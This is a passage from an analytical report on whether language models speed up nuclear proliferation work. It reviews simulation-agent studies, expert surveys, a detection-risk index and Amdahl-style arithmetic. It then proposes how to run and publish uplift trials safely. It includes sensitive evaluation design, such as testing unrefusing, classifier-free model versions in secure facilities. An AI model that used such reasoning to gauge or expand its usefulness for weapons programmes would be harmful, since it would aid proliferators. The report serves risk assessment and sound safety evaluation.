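An experienced analyst often knows roughly what a calculation should show before running it. In the simplest case that Abulawi and colleagues used, coolant flows through a pipe with a perfectly insulated wall and no source of heat, so it must leave at the same temperature it entered. If the program gives a different temperature, the analyst knows the input is wrong, whereas a novice may accept the result because the calculation finished and the graph looks smooth.

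Most problems are less simple, but experts have other ways to check a result. They can check whether the energy going into a system equals the energy coming out, change one input to see whether the result moves in the right direction, or compare the calculation with measurements of a real system. They can also tell which of an agent's assumed values are unreasonable and which don't matter, while a list of those values doesn't tell a novice much.

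Of the 82 complete files that ran under Ji and Boriskina's agent, 25 (30 percent) gave wrong results, so the reviewer's ability to catch errors matters a great deal. A reviewer who accepted all the good files and caught four fifths of the bad ones would leave 5 wrong results among 62, or 8 percent. The four fifths is an invented figure, because the researchers did not test reviewers.

An expert checking a model's work may also look for mistakes in the wrong place. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), a person with eight years' experience of a geochemistry program answered 75 questions that required running it. That person made mistakes in setting up the simulation, not in reading the output. GPT-5.4 sometimes had the right value in its output but did not use it, which accounted for 12 of the 55 mistakes that an expert reviewed. The comparison is weak because only one person took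 part, but it suggests that someone who checks an agent's work only where people usually make mistakes will miss some of the agent's.

An agent saves little time if an expert needs almost as long to review an input file as to write one. The three main studies count successes, and one also reports computing costs, but none reports how long a proper review took.

### What AI does for well-equipped teams

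The Genesis Mission is a US Department of Energy programme that connects AI systems to the national laboratories' supercomputers, data and research facilities. The government launched it in November 2025 to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. According to POWER's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on 'PROMETHEUS' AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines*, the goals for civil nuclear energy are to bring commercial plants into service at least twice as fast and to cut their operating costs by more than half, while keeping people involved throughout.

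Prometheus, which Idaho National Laboratory leads and works on with the chip company NVIDIA, is the main project for pursuing those goals. According to World Nuclear News' *Prometheus project selected for federal support* (2026), it will receive $60 million over three years, the largest award among nearly 300 Genesis projects. The award reflects how much the government expects from AI, but it isn't evidence that AI has shortened any schedule yet.

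The project's design accounts for some of the failures described above. The laboratory plans to train models on government supercomputers and check them against measurements from its own facilities, which include test reactors. It also employs people who can recognise a bad result. A state without a nuclear industry has none of this, so success at Idaho would be weak evidence of what such a state could do with the same model.

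The NNSA makes a more direct claim of success. On June 24, 2026, it announced Aires Tide, a vehicle that measures the conditions a nuclear weapon would meet on the way to its target. Defense Daily's *NNSA introduces AI flight test vehicle* reports the agency as saying that AI, powerful computers and 3D printing took the vehicle from concept to flight testing faster and more cheaply than traditional methods would have. In *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, NNSA head Brandon Williams (2026) says the agency's engineers are showing that AI and 3D printing can deliver "at a fraction of the time and expense of traditional programs".

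These claims may well be true, but the agency is describing its own project, and Williams is arguing for wider use of the same methods. The overall saving doesn't show how much AI contributed, because printing parts is often quicker than machining them and the team had two of the most powerful computers ever built. Aires Tide is also a test vehicle, not a warhead, and it has nothing to do with producing fissile material.

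How the NNSA used the model is more informative than the claimed saving. Its laboratories licensed a commercial model with protections configured for national security work and ran it on classified computers with no outside connection. Weapons scientists supplied the expertise, and the model had access to government resources that no outsider has. Williams writes that not just anyone can tell an AI system to design a nuclear weapon or delivery vehicle and get something useful. He has an interest in reassuring the public, but the civil studies partly support him, since the models they tested did poorly without documents, software and checks. If the claimed saving is real and AI contributed to it, Aires Tide is an example of AI making experts more capable.

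### The gap on enrichment and reprocessing

There is much less public evidence on whether models can do useful engineering work in enrichment or reprocessing than there is for reactors. One sign of work in this area is *SHINE Selected for Two DOE Genesis Mission Projects* (2026), an August announcement from SHINE Technologies, which wants to recycle used nuclear fuel. SHINE will lead a project to develop an AI system that helps engineers compare designs for recycling processes, with Argonne National Laboratory as its technical partner. The announcement contains plans but no results, and the partners already have radiochemical experience and operating data.

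Evidence is lacking because researchers who test a model need tasks with known answers, software they are allowed to run and permission to publish. Reactor engineers often have all of these, because laboratories and regulators have shared standard problems for decades. In enrichment and reprocessing, governments classify or control much of the information, and companies keep some of the rest secret. Even civil research at Oak Ridge ran into a mild form of this problem when models failed to produce working inputs for export-controlled software. Almeldein and colleagues concluded that further progress would require secure AI systems for classified data.

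Another reason is that researchers rightly avoid publishing such tests. A good test needs correct answers, and making those public for enrichment or reprocessing would help a proliferator even if every model failed the test. The lack of published successes is therefore not evidence that models do badly. Governments and companies may have unpublished results.

The results from reactor modelling don't fill this gap, because an agent's skill at recovering from error messages doesn't show that it can help people recover from a breakdown in a plant. A simulation program usually reports a faulty input quickly, and a failed attempt does almost no harm, so the agents in these studies improved by trying again. In a plant, a mistake may not show for months, its cause may be unclear, and it may ruin equipment that the operator can't easily replace.

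The simulation manual also contained all the information the model needed, even if the model used it badly. No such manual exists for running an industrial plant, where operators have to deal with wear, impure materials, faulty instruments and colleagues who leave. Much of what they know about these problems is tacit. Even in simulation, producing a correct file is only part of the engineering. Ji and Boriskina point out that engineers must also estimate uncertainty, interpret the results and compare them with experiments. Li and colleagues leave qualified users to choose the models and acceptance standards.

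The studies are still somewhat relevant to the fuel cycle. Only one of the eight areas that Li and colleagues tested is specific to reactors. The other seven are general physics and engineering, such as how heat spreads through a solid, and many large engineering projects need calculations of this kind. An agent could save a skilled team some routine work even in a field where nobody has tested it, provided the team can tell when the agent is wrong.

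## How much capability do models add, and for whom?

An agent that does routine calculations saves a skilled team some labour. How much this helps a proliferator depends on how much of its programme consists of such work and what other help it has. Nobody has published an experiment that measures this for enrichment or reprocessing, so any estimate has to rest on history, expert opinion, tests in related fields and arithmetic.

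### Model, literature and specialist compared

| | Published literature | Experienced specialist | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Very wide, except for what governments classify or nobody wrote down | Narrow but deep | Very wide, with most of the same gaps as the literature |
| Reliability | Readers can check it, but it contains errors and omits failures | High within the person's own field | Uneven, and mistakes sound as fluent as correct answers |
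| Fitting advice to a situation | The reader has to do this | Very good, especially on site | Good if the user describes the situation well |
| Tacit skill | Little | The main source of it | Some written tips from practitioners, but no demonstration or practice |
| Availability | Permanent, for anyone who can find and understand it | Scarce, and the person may leave | Immediate, for a whole staff at once |
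| Cost | Low, apart from the reader's time | High | Low to use, high to adapt to a specialised field |
| Risk of exposure | Low | High, because governments watch such people | Depends on who runs the model, since a company can review the use of its own service |

A real team would combine these sources, and the combination matters more than any single source. A team with a specialist can use a language model to work faster and rely on the specialist to catch its mistakes. A team with only the literature and a model has two sources with similar gaps, so one is a poor check on the other. The experts whom Bajema and Zarka interviewed thought AI was most valuable alongside skilled people who could interpret its results and spot errors.

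The cost row covers both using a public chatbot, which is free or requires a small fee, and adapting a model to a specialised field, which takes computing power, carefully prepared data and people who know how to do it. Bajema and Zarka expect these requirements to keep many proliferators from trying to adapt a model. They also think a proliferator would first ask whether its existing methods were good enough. Scientists solved many of the relevant problems decades ago, and most states and groups have preferred methods they already knew to untested ones.

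That argument is good for custom systems but much weaker for chatbots, because an engineer loses nothing by asking a question and can ignore a bad answer. The programme's staff may use a chatbot as they use a search engine, without any leader deciding to adopt AI.

### How much time could a model save?

Suppose that knowledge work takes up a share p of a programme's time, and that a model speeds up this work s times. Everything else takes as long as before, so

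new time ÷ old time = (1 − p) + p/s.

Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine. In a hypothetical case, a model makes knowledge work five times as fast. If that work takes 15 percent of the programme's time, the total falls to 0.85 + 0.03 = 0.88, a saving of 12 percent. If it takes half the time, the total falls to 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, a saving of 40 percent. For a ten-year programme, the first saving is a little over a year and the second is four years.

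| Share of time spent on knowledge work (p) | Saving if the model doubles its speed | Saving at five times the speed | Saving if it takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 7.5% | 12% | 15% |
| 50% | 25% | 40% | 50% |

When p is 15 percent, a model that did all the knowledge work instantly would save only 3 percentage points more than one that did it at five times the speed. So people who agree that p is small should give similar answers even if they disagree about how good AI will become. Disagreement about p alone will produce widely different answers.

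Much of the dispute about AI and nuclear proliferation is a disagreement about p, although the people involved rarely put it that way. They disagree partly because it is unclear what work p should include. Reading, calculating, planning and writing software clearly count, while pouring concrete and waiting for a delivery do not. Learning from practice is harder to classify. A team that runs a machine until it breaks and then works out why has gained knowledge, but it spent most of the time building and running the machine. Counting all learning as knowledge work therefore gives a higher p than counting only the desk work. The narrower definition is right for this formula because p should include only work that a model can speed up.

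The formula also assumes that tasks follow one another. If the designers would have finished long before the building was ready, making them faster saves no time. The value of s can also be less than 1. If a model's bad advice makes a team's knowledge work take a quarter longer, and p is 50 percent, the whole programme takes 12.5 percent longer. Pakistan's trouble with Khan's centrifuge plans suggests that bad advice from any source can cause such delays.

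### The expert survey

The year-long study for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency is the most systematic attempt so far to collect expert judgement on the question. Bajema and Zarka summarise their view on nuclear weapons in the heading "Efficiency, Not Accessibility", meaning that they do not expect AI to make a programme possible for actors that could not have run one before.

The survey had about 150 questions on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Respondents could skip questions outside their expertise, and between 20 and 42 people answered each of the main nuclear questions. They included engineers, policy specialists and AI experts, mostly from the United States and allied countries.

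On enrichment and reprocessing, respondents thought AI might help optimise and troubleshoot enrichment, but that the complexity of the process and a shortage of data would limit how much it could help. They expected more from predictive AI, which learns to forecast results from measurements, than from generative AI, which includes language models. Most agreed that predictive tools could aid weapon design if they had good data. They thought generative AI would help modestly, and less with specialised or classified designs. Across all three kinds of weapon, the study describes AI as "an accelerator, not an equaliser". The experts expected the largest near-term effects in planning, operational support and disinformation, none of which produces fissile material.

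In the formula's terms, these experts believed that p is small, or that models speed up only part of it. They know the physical side of the work, so their view deserves weight. But Bajema and Zarka summarise the answers with words such as "most" instead of giving counts, and most of 20 people could be 11. They chose people who advise or support governments, which is sensible for a policy study but may favour established opinion. They also warn that nuclear experts can become complacent about AI because the nuclear field moves much more slowly.

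The study is not entirely consistent about cost. It concludes that AI does not significantly reduce the overall cost of a nuclear weapons programme, yet it lists lower infrastructure and personnel costs among the factors driving the use of AI in such programmes. The savings may be real but small relative to the total, though the study gives no figures to confirm this.

Bajema and Zarka thought AI might begin to enable new capabilities within five to ten years, as it was combined with other technologies and better data. They pointed especially to robots that could do hands-on work and to models that had mastered the basic laws of physics and chemistry. Either could raise p by moving work from the workshop to the computer.

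### Knowledge and material as separate barriers

At its workshops on theft and sabotage, the Frontier Model Forum found that the main bottleneck was material rather than knowledge. Its preliminary conclusion was that testing and strengthening security at nuclear sites may deserve more attention than the capabilities of AI models.

A second invented example shows why. Suppose an actor needs both knowledge and material, with a 50 percent chance of getting the necessary knowledge and a 10 percent chance of getting the material. Its chance of success is 0.5 × 0.1 = 5 percent. If a model raises the first chance to 80 percent but doesn't change the second, the chance of success rises to 0.8 × 0.1 = 8 percent.

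This is a 60 percent increase in the chance of a nuclear weapon, or an increase of 3 percentage points. Both descriptions are accurate, but the relative figure is a better measure of the model's effect and the absolute figure is a better measure of the danger. Three points is small next to the 92 percent chance that the actor still fails, but it is not negligible when the outcome is a nuclear weapon. The example also supports the Frontier Model Forum's practical advice. If better security halved the chance of obtaining material to 5 percent, the chance of success would fall to 4 percent, lower than it was without the model.

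The multiplication is valid only if help with knowledge doesn't change the chance of obtaining material. That is roughly true for a thief, since understanding nuclear physics doesn't help someone break into a vault. But experts at the workshops worried that AI could gather scattered public information about nuclear sites and reduce the expertise needed to plan an attack. Such information about guards and buildings has little to do with nuclear engineering, but it could raise the chance of obtaining material.

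For a state that makes its own material, knowledge affects both probabilities. If the same advice also raised the chance of obtaining material from 10 to 15 percent, the chance of success would be 0.8 × 0.15 = 12 percent, more than double the starting figure.

The agreement between the two studies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, which published Bajema and Zarka's study, partnered with the Frontier Model Forum on its workshops. The Forum's members are AI developers, for whom it would be convenient if the remedy lay with the operators of nuclear sites. Still, specialists were calling fissile material the main constraint long before chatbots existed, so the finding does not depend on either organization.

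### Experts who expect more

Other specialists are more worried. Shaw, Williams and colleagues interviewed 32 experts on nuclear security and technology for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2025). Several were seriously concerned that AI, combined with advanced manufacturing, could make weapons-usable material easier to obtain. They thought AI might make tacit knowledge more accessible, help to design research programmes and identify dead ends sooner.

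The last possibility would matter most for p. If a team could use a model to rule out experiments, it would save time on workshop work as well as desk research. A specialist can often rule them out from experience, but a language model would have to learn how from published failures, which are scarce, or reason it out. Models may become good at this reasoning, but the concern comes from interviews, which did not test whether any model can do it.

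The same experts stressed how hard it is to create and maintain a nuclear weapons enterprise. Shaw and colleagues present the range of views they heard, not a consensus, and they don't say how many of the 32 shared this worry. Their study was mainly about the security of existing nuclear forces, and they deliberately left out uplift to weaker actors.

*AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, June 2026) opens with Anthropic's decision in April to restrict access to Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws. That is good evidence of how quickly AI can change one field. But hacking takes place almost entirely on computers, so progress there is weak evidence about fuel-cycle engineering, where people have to build a plant.

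### Allison and Herzog's index

Allison and Herzog have made the most formal case for concern. They describe a race between technologies that help a proliferator avoid detection and technologies that help others detect it. They give each side an abstract score, P for the proliferator and D for the detectors, and call the difference the Relative Advantage Index (RAI):

RAI = P − D.

P is a score, unrelated to the share p. Allison and Herzog set it at 20 today and D at 50, so the index starts at −30, well in the detectors' favour. P then rises along an S-shaped curve, quickly at first and more slowly as it nears a ceiling of 120. D rises in occasional jumps, because governments have tended to improve detection only after a crisis.

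They then convert the index into the chance that others detect a covert programme:

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ (1 + exp(0.4 × RAI)).

At today's value of −30, detection is almost certain. The chance of detection is 55 percent when the two sides are level, and it never falls below 10 percent. The calculation uses an assumed rate of 0.05 covert attempts a year, or one every twenty years. The expected number of undetected attempts is this rate multiplied by each year's chance that an attempt goes undetected, added up over ten years.

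The six main scenarios combine three speeds of AI progress with two detection policies. P at first doubles about every three years under "Limited AI", every 25 months under "Disruptive AI" and every seven months under "Transformative AI". Detection improves either by two ordinary steps of 5 and 4 points or by a "moonshot" of three steps of 12, 10 and 10 points that begins in the first year. Allison and Herzog also run versions in which more states try to proliferate when proliferators have a large lead, which can raise the rate of attempts as much as fourfold.

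| Chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years | Ordinary detection | Moonshot | Ordinary detection, more states try | Moonshot, more states try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 16% | About 0% | 16% | About 0% |
| Disruptive AI | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog conclude that early investment in detection works well if AI progresses at a moderate pace. If it progresses very fast, they think governments would gain more from controlling the technology and from reducing states' reasons to want a weapon.

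Allison and Herzog call the index a "heuristic framework" for organising the problem, not a tool for prediction. The warning matters because the percentages look more like forecasts than they are. In the detection formula, the chance of detection drops sharply, from 90 to 20 percent, as the index moves from about −5 to +5, so the results depend almost entirely on when P overtakes D. Under Limited AI with ordinary detection, that happens after 6.3 years and leaves 3.7 years of the decade. Multiplying 3.7 years by 0.05 attempts a year and a 90 percent chance of escaping notice gives the 0.17 undetected attempts that they report, which corresponds to the 16 percent in the table. Under Transformative AI, P overtakes D after about 13 months, and the same multiplication gives their figure of 0.40. The crossing dates follow from starting scores and growth rates that Allison and Herzog chose.

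The near-zero risk under Limited AI with a moonshot is just as sensitive to those choices. The detectors are ahead by only 2 points at the end of the decade, and if they stopped improving then, P would overtake them about four months later.

The calculation also has no term for whether a programme succeeds, which is a bigger problem for judging uplift. Libya's programme would have counted as an undetected attempt if nobody had noticed it, even though it never produced any weapons material. The ceiling on P, meant to represent physical limits such as how much material a plant can process, is 120, far above the best detection score of 82. In these scenarios, physical limits can therefore slow a proliferator down but never keep P below the detection score.

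P also combines AI with other technologies, and its growth rates come from general measures of technical progress. The middle rate, for example, matches both the rule that chips double in complexity every two years and the time between the releases of GPT-4 and o3. Neither measures how quickly AI improves anyone's ability to run a covert nuclear programme. A model twice as good at mathematics might help a centrifuge team a lot, a little or not at all.

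Allison and Herzog explain their rate of attempts by assuming that each of roughly ten advanced states with complete fuel-cycle knowledge has a 0.5 percent chance of starting a secret programme in any year. They get a similar figure, 0.06 a year, by counting programmes that began after 1991 and were later discovered. But these ten states have the least to learn from a language model. If AI changed their behaviour, it would probably be by changing how likely they thought they were to be caught.

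The largest numbers in the table come from the assumption that more states would try. Allison and Herzog say they had no precedent for those settings and chose them for plausibility. In their checks, the risk was especially sensitive to how strongly states respond to a proliferator's advantage. So the index is most useful for showing which beliefs would justify alarm. For someone who expects AI to advance quickly but doubts that more states would want a bomb, the relevant figure is 33 percent rather than 76 percent, and even the lower figure measures attempts, not weapons.

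### Does it matter that states managed without models?

Kemp argued that nearly all states could now develop a basic centrifuge without foreign help. If he is right, models might matter less, because engineers have built centrifuges without them, or more, because a model could bring other teams up to the level of those that succeeded.

A high baseline leaves little room for uplift. If a team would have an 80 percent chance of developing a centrifuge anyway, a model can add at most 20 percentage points. A model couldn't save much time either. Kemp estimates that independent programmes took about two years on average to complete a centrifuge, so a 40 percent saving would be less than ten months. The team would still have to build a plant and keep it running, and practice probably matters more there.

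The second argument depends on there being states that lack the knowledge and little else. If Kemp is right that nearly every state could already do the work, few such states exist, and most of the additional teams would have to come from very weak states or private groups, which also lack money, industry or territory. But Kemp may be too optimistic about what states can do. Iran's long struggle with enrichment suggests that a state can have capable engineers and still find the work very hard. A model might help a state in that position, so doubts about Kemp's claim are a reason to think models could make more difference.

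A model could also increase the number of attempts by making leaders think the task is easier, whether or not it is. If two programmes each have a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10 percent. If models raise each programme's chance to 8 percent, the combined chance rises to about 15 percent. If the number of programmes also doubles to four, it rises to about 28 percent, so in this example the extra attempts add more risk than the extra skill.

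Serious nuclear weapons projects did not become much more frequent as the technology became easier. Hymans counts seven from the 1940s to the 1960s and ten in the four decades after 1970, a little over two per decade in both periods. This is only a rough test of whether easier technology leads to more attempts, because the later decades also brought the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tighter controls, which may have prevented a rise. Even so, it makes a fourfold increase in attempts look high.

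On balance, Kemp's history suggests that models matter less to proliferation, though enrichment is no less dangerous. If states can already enrich uranium without AI, the danger existed before the models, and restricting them would not remove it.

### The likely gain for each type of actor

Models add almost nothing for non-state groups that want to make their own material. Such a group has a tiny chance of building and hiding a plant, and that chance would stay tiny however good the model became. The effect on theft is harder to judge because the useful information would concern a particular site. The site's operators and regulators are better placed than an AI developer to know which information is sensitive and keep it out of public view.

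A wealthy but poorly managed state, as Libya was, would probably gain little from a model, because its leaders would be no better at judging the model's answers than at judging the specialists they paid.

A state with an established nuclear industry would mostly gain speed, because its chance of success is already high and would hardly change. Its engineers can check a model's answers against their own records and measurements, so they can use a fallible model safely and begin straight away. If p is around 15 percent for such a state, the model would shorten the programme by perhaps a tenth. That could still matter to other governments, which would have less time to respond.

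Bajema and Zarka's interviews suggest that states with strong technical expertise and resources gain most. From their analysis of nuclear trends, they expect a larger effect on countries newly seeking a weapon than on established nuclear powers, which have already refined their designs. Both can be true if the state that gains most has good engineers and enough money but no experience with enrichment or reprocessing.

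The most plausible candidate for a substantial gain is a state that has many questions a model can answer, and people who can tell a sensible answer from a foolish one in neighbouring subjects. It would still need equipment, years of practice and leaders who let the engineers work, so a moderate gain seems more likely than a transformation.

This estimate is also the least certain. Good chemists and mechanical engineers may catch most of a model's errors in an unfamiliar field, or only the obvious ones, and we can't tell which from high scores on nuclear exams. If they catch most, p could be fairly large for this kind of state, because it would otherwise spend years working out what others already know. If they don't, the model would speed up the state's work on paper, but it would discover the remaining errors only at the plant.

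## How could the added capability be measured safely?

An experiment could test whether good engineers catch a model's mistakes in an unfamiliar field. The usual design is a randomised uplift trial, in which everyone gets the same task and the same amount of time, but only some participants, chosen at random, can use a model. The groups should therefore differ in little besides access to the model, an advantage that historical studies of foreign help never had.

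### The largest laboratory trial so far

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind in a physical biology laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a virus that doesn't cause disease and never combined the tasks into one procedure. Nobody taught the participants or told them which materials to use.

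One group of 76 people had the internet with AI tools blocked. The other group of 77 had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 with models did (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent range from 0.24 to 2.62. Nine successes are too few to tell whether models cut the success rate by as much as three quarters or more than doubled it.

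Other measures favoured the models slightly. On a cell-growing task, 69 percent succeeded with models and 55 percent without, and the group with models was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues afterwards added an analysis of all five tasks, which put the benefit on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit seems likely, but the trial was too small to establish it. The researchers had planned for success rates of 19 and 40 percent, but at the internet group's actual rate, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting doubled odds of success.

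The models also dated from mid-2025, and developers have since replaced them with more capable ones. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

Zhang and colleagues tested models of the same period on biology problems that novices could solve at a computer, and got a very different result. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices with the internet alone. The most likely reason for the difference is that a model can supply most of what a written problem requires, but much less of what laboratory work requires. In the laboratory trial, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A nuclear trial could also show a large or small effect depending on whether it tests desk work or hands-on work, so it should include both.

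### Why nobody should run this trial on the fuel cycle

A trial in which volunteers tried to enrich uranium or separate plutonium would be unacceptable even if they all failed. The researchers would have to write the tasks and correct answers and record every useful exchange with the model, and together these documents would amount to a guide for proliferators. Any participants who succeeded would have learned how to do it. Hong and colleagues could replace a dangerous virus with a harmless one, but a working centrifuge cascade is sensitive whatever gas runs through it.

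It would also be impractical, because no laboratory could give hundreds of volunteers a plant each, and the models would be out of date long before anyone finished. Researchers also cannot recruit the engineers of a secret weapons programme. Paskov and colleagues found that studies of misuse have to rely on stand-ins, whose motives and constraints differ from those of real adversaries. A paper exercise would not need a plant, but the researchers would still have to write the answers.

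### A harmless substitute

Researchers could study similar reasoning on equipment unrelated to the fuel cycle. Participants might take over a bottling line or a large building's heating system, find faults that the organisers had planted, and bring the equipment up to a required performance. They would have to interpret incomplete readings, decide which explanation to check first, and notice when advice did not fit the machine. The organisers would know the right answers, and nobody would learn anything sensitive.

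One group of participants would have a technical library, internet search and ordinary software, and would serve as the baseline. A second group would have the same resources and a model. A third would have the same resources and an experienced human mentor for a fixed number of hours. Suppose that 20 percent of the baseline group succeed, compared with 35 percent of those with the model and 50 percent of those with the mentor. The model then raises the success rate by 15 percentage points and the mentor raises it by 30, so the model provides half of the mentor's benefit.

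Several mentors should take part so that the result doesn't depend on one person's ability. The organisers must also decide whether mentors can only send messages or can stand beside the machine. Limiting them to messages makes the comparison with a chatbot fairer, but on-site mentoring is closer to the help Pakistan received from Chinese technicians. The most useful participants would be qualified engineers from other fields, because states with such people are the most likely to gain substantially from a model.

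This trial could show whether a model helps capable people work with unfamiliar equipment, how much of a mentor's help it replaces, and how often people act on its bad advice. It would not measure how much information a model can provide about enrichment or reprocessing. The trial would probably overstate the model's help with fuel-cycle work, because ordinary equipment is much better documented, with published manuals and many accounts of failures in online forums. Organisers could reduce this bias by using custom-built equipment and withholding part of its documentation.

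Other differences could make the trial understate the help. Participants would have weeks with a model, whereas a state's engineers could spend years learning to use it and could train it on their own records. The trial would also leave out buying equipment, keeping the work secret and coping with interference from leaders. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that a sound trial with a badly chosen measure gives "a credible answer to the wrong question".

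### How many people would it take?

Researchers usually accept a 5 percent chance of announcing an effect that does not exist. They also want 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For two groups of equal size, a standard approximation is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)².

In this formula, n is the number of people in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal-distribution values for the 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. Detecting a rise from 20 to 35 percent requires n = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.0225, or about 136 people per group, so three groups need about 400. In the biology trial, 25 of the 153 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions, so the organisers would need to recruit about 490 people to allow for similar losses.

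Small changes in the assumptions can make the trial much larger. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5 percent for new claims about AI. Success rates may also be lower than expected, as Hong and colleagues found.

| Assumption | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 20% against 35%, as above | 136 |
| The same, at the stricter 0.5% level | 230 |
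| The same, but graders misjudge one result in ten | 234 |
| Model at 35% against mentor at 45% | 373 |
| Both rates a quarter as high (5% against 8.75%) | 711 |

A trial with 136 people in each group could detect that the model helps, but would probably miss a 10-point difference between the model and the mentor. Even if the measured gain were exactly the expected 15 points, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from roughly 5 to 25 points.

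Finding 400 engineers with weeks to spare would be hard. A trial could use fewer people if each attempted several tasks, some with the model and some without, as ten of the participants did for Zhang and colleagues. However, people may carry what they learned from the model into the next task. A very small trial is a poor alternative. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that AI agents helped people reproduce the computations in 20 scientific papers, but only five people took part, all co-authors of the study.

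*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes what people do rather than pursue statistical power, because regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer from these studies. Detailed records would show why participants trusted a wrong answer, which a success rate can't. But developers make yes-or-no decisions about releasing models, and they need to know the size of the effect to make them. A trial could record the work closely and still recruit enough people to estimate the effect.

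### Keeping the comparison honest

Graders should not know which group produced the work. In the biology trial, two coordinators collected the samples and mixed the groups' samples together, so the assessors saw only codes. Written work is harder to disguise because graders may recognise a model's prose, so participants should submit their findings on a standard form. Where possible, work should be graded by measurement, for example by testing whether the repaired system holds its temperature for a day. Two experts should grade the rest separately, using criteria they agreed in advance.

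The literature group might also use a model secretly. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a 2025 standard for reporting tests of AI models, notes that participants can easily do this after hours. If a fifth of the literature group cheated and gained the full benefit, the group's success rate would rise from 20 to 23 percent, which would hide a fifth of the model's effect. Hong and colleagues supplied locked-down laptops, but four of the 76 people in their internet group still admitted to occasionally using AI.

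### Testing the nuclear part in secure facilities

A trial on heating systems needs a companion test of what the model knows about nuclear work, which only people with the right clearance can run. NNSA already tests Anthropic's models in this way. Like the specialists who questioned o1, the testers need a version that doesn't refuse. It should also have no classifiers, because a state might obtain a model whose protections someone has removed. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers offers a precedent. According to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories give outside evaluators the versions with the fewest safety measures, under strict security. For nuclear tests, the model should run on computers with no outside connection, and the questions and answers should stay in the building.

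The testers could also ask the model about the harmless equipment from the trial. If it answered nuclear questions about as reliably as these, the trial would be a reasonable guide to the fuel cycle. If it did much worse on the nuclear questions, the trial would overstate the danger.

The Frontier Model Forum proposes, as possible future work, tests for dangerous nuclear capabilities that use no sensitive or classified information. It points out that developers without access to realistic threat information struggle to design tests or decide which results should worry them. The Forum was thinking of theft and sabotage, but a trial on ordinary equipment would also need no sensitive or classified information. An unclassified test can still be harmful, because a set of questions on enrichment would point readers to the important public sources, as the bibliography deleted from the Nth Country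 report would have done.

### Publishing conclusions without the content

Experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested that advisory boards should judge what is safe to publish, and that different readers could receive different amounts of detail. The study by Hong and colleagues had such a board, with specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security, and it authorised publication. Two of the study's funders each had a representative on the board, including the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. A board for nuclear results would be more credible without representatives of AI developers or their association.

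A public summary can safely report who took part, how long they had, what each group could use, which version of the model they used and whether it could refuse requests. It should give the success rates with their ranges, the smallest effect the study could have detected, and what the study did not test. It should leave out the nuclear questions, the answers and the transcripts. It should also leave out which topics the model handled best, since a proliferator could use that information to judge when to trust it.

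A complete claim from the trial on ordinary equipment might read: "Among mechanical engineers new to this equipment, access to the model raised the share who repaired it within two weeks by 15 percentage points (95 percent range 5 to 25), compared with literature alone." Outside researchers could check the data behind this claim. A second cleared team that does not answer to the first would have to check the data from classified tests.

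NNSA should publish regardless of the result. If it promised to issue the same kind of short summary on a fixed date after every round of tests, its silence would be easier to interpret. It might want to delay a summary that would reveal a model's usefulness for proliferation until the developer had strengthened the model's protections, though the delay would itself be a hint.

### Repeating the tests

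A trial takes months, and the model can change during that time. Participants in the biology trial received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more requests after the team started designing its study. Developers could prevent this by keeping a fixed version available until the trial ends.

Evaluators can't repeat a 400-person trial for every model release, but they can run automated tests each time, and a large jump in scores could trigger a new trial. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from governments in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends using the same scoring criteria each time, keeping test questions private and checking automated grades against human judgement. Each new trial should have its own literature-only group, because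 people's skill with AI changes from year to year. Adding a group that uses an older model would show how much of any increase came from the new one.

### Which results would change the level of concern?

Before the trial, the organisers should state the smallest gain that would change a decision. If they choose 10 percentage points, a result with a range from −3 to 6 points would lower concern about the kind of help they tested, even though it is not statistically significant. A range from −5 to 20 is also not significant, but it would be inconclusive because it includes gains above 10. The biology trial's main result is inconclusive in this way, so it is weak grounds for reassurance.

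The most worrying result would be engineers from other fields doing nearly as well with a model as with a mentor, including on hands-on tasks and poorly documented equipment. It would be more worrying still if they caught most of the model's errors, if the gain grew from one trial to the next, or if secure tests found the model equally reliable on nuclear questions. The results would be less worrying if the mentor group stayed far ahead, if the model stopped helping when documentation was sparse, or if participants with the model wasted more time on wrong explanations than those without it.

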